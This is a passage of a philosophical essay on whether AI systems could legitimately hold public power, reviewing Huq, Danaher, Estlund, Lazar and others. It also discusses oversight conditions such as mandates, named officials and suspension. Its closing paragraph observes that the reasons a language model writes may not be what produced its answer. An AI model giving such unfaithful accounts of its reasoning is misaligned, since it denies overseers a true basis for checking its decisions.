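American law has no general right of this kind. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone applies a similar idea to employment. If a rule forbids only decisions by AI alone, an employer can comply by having a manager approve each dismissal. How much the rule protects workers then depends on whether the manager considers anything besides the system's recommendation.

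### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no general justification for such a right against the state. Accuracy can't justify it, because machines will often make fewer errors than people at tasks that both can do. American courts also understand due process as requiring an acceptable rate of error across all cases, not a correct result in each.

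Huq is also not persuaded that people have a right to take part in the decision for its own sake. Even the right to a lawyer mostly lets a defendant choose who will speak for him, so he need not take part personally. Huq adds that people design and train these systems, so the real dispute is about when humans should be involved.

Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision," one that respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq warns that individual appeals can add errors. If mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades, human reviewers may raise grades that were correct. He therefore wants reviewers to examine the tool's overall performance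 as well as single cases.

Insisting on human decisions can also lead to worse results. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

But another of Huq's examples shows why reviewing a tool's overall performance isn't enough. The government denied housing assistance to Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. A tool can be right about nearly everyone and still use the wrong records for one applicant. That applicant needs to see the records, correct them and have someone act on the correction. A right to this is narrower than a right to a human decision, and Huq's proposal has room for it under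 due process.

Huq also says machines shouldn't be used where there is no suitable outcome to predict, or where the decision involves a morally charged judgement. Those limits exclude much of what worries Susienka and Tasioulas, such as how severely to punish someone. They may even exclude part of the disability claim. A doctor can check whether the woman can walk 200 metres, but whether it is reasonable to expect someone in that much pain to take a desk job is partly a moral question.

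## Public power, participation and legitimacy

An appeal can get one woman her disability benefit, but it can't change the rules the agency applies to everyone. Somebody has to decide how much pain claimants should be expected to work despite, and that decision binds everyone, including people who voted against it. Under the fifth premise of the outperformance argument, such decisions should go to whatever makes them best.

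A government might let an AI system set interest rates, a power that unelected central banks already hold in many countries. It might also let one set the sentencing scale, the table judges use to decide roughly how long a burglar or an arsonist should spend in prison.

Whether a machine could rightfully make these decisions depends partly on what makes power legitimate. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), describes three views. Pure instrumentalists think a decision procedure is legitimate to the extent that it produces good results, such as less crime. Pure proceduralists judge legitimacy by the procedure itself, for example whether those affected could understand it and contribute to it. A mixed view considers both the results and the procedure.

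Danaher holds the mixed view. A pure instrumentalist might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, while a pure proceduralist might have to approve of a process that clearly led to a terrible decision, as long as it listened respectfully to everyone. Instrumentalists can reply that the witnesses' suffering is itself a bad result. That answer works for cruelty, but it is less convincing for people who are governed well and have no say, since they may not suffer in any way an instrumentalist could count.

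### The argument for rule by the knowledgeable

Rule by those who know best is called epistocracy. David Estlund, who named the expert/boss fallacy, set out the case for it in order to resist it. In Danaher's restatement, the argument goes like this:

1. Some public decisions are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on how people reached them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions those are.
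3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power.
4. Therefore, power is more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds it.

The first step is hard to deny, because anyone who thinks slavery was wrong even where most voters supported it already accepts it. The second is also hard to deny, unless everyone judges public questions equally well. The third applies the fifth premise of the outperformance argument to a whole public.

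Estlund objects that power over people needs a justification they can understand and could reasonably accept. Even if a group knows best, it may be unable to explain its decisions to everyone else, or even to itself.

Danaher adopts a correction by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who points out that the knowledgeable need not be a fixed class of superior people. A group might know best about one kind of decision, for a limited time. This makes the argument more plausible, and it means the argument can also apply to a machine that is good only at setting interest rates.

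### Danaher's worry about algorithms

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do, even if officials still sign every order.

Danaher uses the example of an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products end up side by side. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm directs them. Danaher expects something similar in government, where an agency adopts a simple system for good reasons, then more complex ones, until nobody can follow how they reach decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures have to let people understand and take part in them, so growing reliance on such systems threatens legitimacy.

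Danaher considers a tax agency that uses an algorithm to choose whom to investigate. Citizens could easily learn that it looks for probable tax evaders, but he thinks they should also be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, if not every technical detail. He sees several obstacles to this. Companies and governments keep these systems secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers often can't explain, and each new system is built on top of others.

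Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should dismantle the systems, since they can help an understaffed tax agency catch more evaders and so fund more public services. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from biased officials, and that some of the majority's unease may come from preferring officials who are biased in its favour. Danaher doesn't fully accept this, since programmers can build in their own biases, but he thinks outright resistance would give up the possible gains.

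He then looks for ways to keep both the systems and the public's participation, and finds problems with each:

- *Human review.* Nobody can properly review a system that nobody can interpret. If the law allowed only interpretable systems, most citizens would still depend on experts to interpret them, which brings back epistocracy.
- *Enhancing human minds.* Drugs or implants might make people somewhat cleverer, but not clever enough to follow a process that uses billions of pieces of data.
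- *Watching the authorities.* Citizens with their own cameras and recorders could collect evidence about officials, but this wouldn't tell them how an algorithm had used the data.
- *Personal AI assistants.* An assistant could explain the government's systems to its user, but other people would have designed it, and she might simply defer to it.

Danaher thinks a combination of review and enhancement might work, but he doubts that the technology will arrive in time.

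The AI assistant is much more practical now than it was in 2016. A citizen can ask a language model to explain a tax rule, and she can compare answers from rival companies' models so that she doesn't depend on one set of designers. But the assistant still can't explain a model an agency keeps secret, and people are bad at noticing when a fluent answer is false.

Existing governments often fail to meet Danaher's standard too. Few citizens could say which factors human tax inspectors look for, or challenge them. Danaher grants that people already defer to experts in this way, but calls it a compromise that we should overcome if we can. His position is consistent, but it makes opacity a reason to reform government generally as well as to be wary of machines.

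### Whether opacity is the real problem

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes power illegitimate only when opaque government violates the public's rights or officials' obligations to the public. A minister who hides her reasons for raising a tax, for example, prevents voters from judging her at the next election. To Volkov, algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and critics of algocracy would need a new argument.

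A minister who installs an algorithm still owes voters an account of how she is using her power, although Volkov is probably right that the algorithm itself owes them nothing. His point therefore matters most for a hypothetical state in which no official is responsible for the algorithm.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the people who hold power have a duty to explain. He thinks they must normally use their power for justified ends, in the right way, and with a right to use it. In his view, that right comes from authorisation by the people they govern, typically through democratic processes. Using power in the right way includes keeping within set limits, following rules that people know in advance, and answering challenges.

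Lazar adds that the public must be able to tell whether the powerful meet these standards of procedure and authorisation. He imagines a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it stays within its limits. They could not hold it to those limits, so it would lack the kind of legitimacy he describes.

On this view, the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the person refused a benefit. One refused applicant can't see that a system has refused nearly everyone in her town. Lazar also points out that a single person, the head of the company behind COMPAS, could influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures and courts.

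Lazar says that whether an explanation is good depends on what its audience needs it for. Voters who want to know whether a system keeps to its mandate might learn enough from its stated purpose, its error rates and an independent audit. They don't need to be able to rebuild it. His standard is therefore probably easier to meet than Danaher's.

### Accuracy, acceptance and authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that much of the writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with accuracy, fairness or efficiency. They separate who may hold power from how that person uses it and for what ends. They think accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern only the use of power and give no one a right to hold it, just as Darwall's financial expert had no right to give orders.

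They also argue that public acceptance is poor evidence of legitimacy. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. People also tend to stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, so a widely used system may seem legitimate just because it is familiar.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, deliberately uses "legitimacy" in the sense that Stone and Mittelstadt find insufficient, to mean a widespread belief among those subject to power that someone exercises it rightfully. His reason is practical, since the public could refuse to accept even a perfectly benevolent AI system. He wants institutions that people already recognise to make the rules for AI, explain them in familiar terms, and give people a real chance to challenge them. These proposals are sensible and might help to make the power rightful as well as accepted. But a government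 could also win acceptance through clever publicity, which would not give it any right to rule.

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible sources of that right. The first, consent, rarely works for important decisions. A defendant, for example, can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Power might also be justified by reasons that no reasonable person would reject, but such reasons are too general to settle how many people a court may needlessly jail to prevent one crime.

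Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Voters don't have to make the technical decisions. For example, a parliament can license insurers and forbid them to discriminate without setting anyone's premium. Real democracies fall well short of equal influence because money and education give some people more of it, but Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that authorisation by an imperfect democracy still provides some legitimacy.

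### What a people would lose

Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by an AI system that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group. He thinks such rule would still be flawed because it would give a people too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together.

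Citizens can be proud when their country abolishes the death penalty after decades of argument. If an AI system had abolished it before the debate began, the law would be the same, but the people would not have worked out for themselves that it was right.

But other people suffer for this achievement. Prisoners the state executed during those decades might reasonably have preferred the machine. The worry about judges losing their practical wisdom had the same weakness. Donahue's objection also doesn't rule out letting AI make decisions with little moral content.

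### A core that nobody may delegate

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "non-delegable core" of public decisions that governments may never leave to an algorithm, however capable. It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Under this proposal, a human must take part in making these decisions, not just review them afterwards. Where harm builds up over millions of small decisions, as it can when platforms remove posts, the paper instead requires someone to monitor and correct the overall pattern.

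Engin and colleagues argue that a person must be responsible for these decisions because a machine can't be punished or dismissed. They don't claim that machines judge badly, but they warn that officials find it harder to question a system as it improves. They cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

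They give good reasons for requiring an accountable person, but weaker ones for requiring that person to take part in each decision. By their own account, a traditional minister answers to parliament for every decision made under her authority, which must include thousands she never sees. If she can answer for a clerk's decision, it is unclear why she can't answer for a machine's.

They reply that authorisation is "structurally a human relationship." They cite earlier writers, including the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, but don't argue for the claim themselves, although the whole proposal depends on it. Tasioulas's point about a judge's direct responsibility to the person in front of her could supply part of the missing argument, but mainly for criminal trials.

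Engin and colleagues also consider the objection that people have already made the decision by writing the rules a machine follows. They answer that rules can't fully settle decisions in the core in advance. This is true of decisions that need fresh moral judgement, but not of everything else on their list. A speeding fine is coercive, yet a camera and a fixed table of fines can settle most cases. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundaries in each field to later work, and those boundaries will determine whether the proposal is reasonable.

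### An interest rate and a sentencing scale

Suppose parliament sets an inflation target of 2 percent, and a machine forecasts inflation better than the central bank's committee. There is something close to a right answer in this case, and within several years people can compare the machine's record with the committee's. Estlund's first two steps look plausible here.

An inflation target doesn't settle every choice. Suppose inflation is 5 percent. One series of rate rises would bring it down to 2 percent within a year but eliminate 300,000 jobs, while a gentler series would take three years and eliminate 100,000. A machine may forecast both outcomes correctly, but choosing between them means weighing lost jobs against the harm inflation does to people's savings. Central bankers make some of these choices now. If a machine replaced them, parliament would have to write more of these choices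 into law, perhaps by limiting how far unemployment may rise.

The other objections are fairly weak in this case. Few citizens can follow a central bank's models today, and few would consider a well-chosen interest rate a moral achievement for their country. Lazar's requirement still matters. A missed target may result from a bad model or a sudden rise in oil prices, so the public would need an explanation that economists outside the bank could check. It is unclear whether the decision belongs to the non-delegable core, because a rate rise doesn't coerce anyone directly, but a family that loses its home as a result may never recover.

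A machine could also help with a sentencing scale by predicting how each version would affect the number of burglaries and prisoners. But no record shows how much worse arson is than burglary, or how far a sentence should aim to deter others rather than give the offender what he deserves. These questions may have right answers, but nobody can show who is best at finding them, so Estlund's second step fails in practice. Donahue's objection is much stronger here, because a people expresses some of its most serious moral judgements in how it punishes.

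Parliament could have the machine draft several sentencing scales and forecast the effects of each, and then Parliament could choose among them. That would leave the moral choice with elected representatives, provided the drafts really differed. If every draft assumed long sentences, the machine would already have made much of the choice.

### Why not a machine, if a central bank?

Defenders of machine authority can point out that democracies already give great power to unelected experts whom few people understand. They can ask why a committee of economists may set interest rates but a more accurate machine may not.

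The question is more pressing when lives are at stake. Suppose a machine would save 500 more lives a year than the officials who now decide which medicines to approve. Someone who defends the officials because their procedure is better has to explain to 500 families why that procedure justified the deaths. Most of these families never took part in the agency's decisions. Keeping the officials as a check on the machine might not help, since people who can overrule a better system often make its decisions worse.

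This is a strong reply, and some critics partly accept it. Lazar grants that an important enough moral aim can outweigh a lack of legitimacy or authority. Stone and Mittelstadt say that apartheid South Africa was justified in enforcing its law against murder, although the regime was illegitimate. Saving enough lives could therefore justify using the machine.

Central bankers have power because a law gave it to them, and equally good economists at a university have none. Comparing AI systems with such experts therefore supports delegation by law, which usually comes with conditions, but it would not show that accuracy gives a machine a right to decide.

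Caputo describes the conditions that American law places on expert agencies. Agencies know more about their subjects than Congress does, but they may drift from their purpose or come to serve the industries they regulate. Congress must therefore give an agency a guiding principle, and must be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency must let the public comment on proposed rules. It must also give its true reasons for a decision, so that a court can check whether it considered the evidence even if the judges can't tell whether the decision was correct.

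Caputo applies these lessons to AI systems that help govern AI, but they would also suit the interest-rate machine. Parliament could publish the machine's target and limits, and let its mandate expire after five years unless members voted to renew it. A named official could answer for the machine's decisions and suspend it. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give those agencies power. Similarly, someone other than the machine should decide whether it has exceeded its mandate.

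The form of appeal would depend on the decision. One borrower can't sensibly appeal against a national interest rate, but outside economists could have a right to inspect the model and demand a public answer to their criticisms. A prisoner would need a way to challenge both his own sentence and the sentencing scale used to set it.

Parliament would also need to be able to end the mandate in practice, so the central bank would have to keep staff who could set the rate without the machine. Engin and colleagues add that a government can lose control of its decisions if it relies on computers and models for which it can't hold anyone accountable. If a private company could refuse to let officials inspect or change the machine, parliament could do little except switch it off, perhaps in the middle of a financial crisis.

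In one respect, a machine might be easier to supervise than a committee. Examiners could run it on 20 years of old data, or change one unemployment figure and see whether the interest rate moved as it should, but they can't make a committee repeat a meeting with one fact changed. Caputo thinks such technical checks might eventually reveal more about why a machine decides as it does than people can learn about why a human agency does.

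The duty to give true reasons would be the hardest condition for a machine to meet, because the reasons a language model writes may not be what produced its answer. This matters more for a sentencing scale, where people would have to judge the machine mainly by its reasons, than for interest rates, where they can judge it largely by what happens to prices and jobs.
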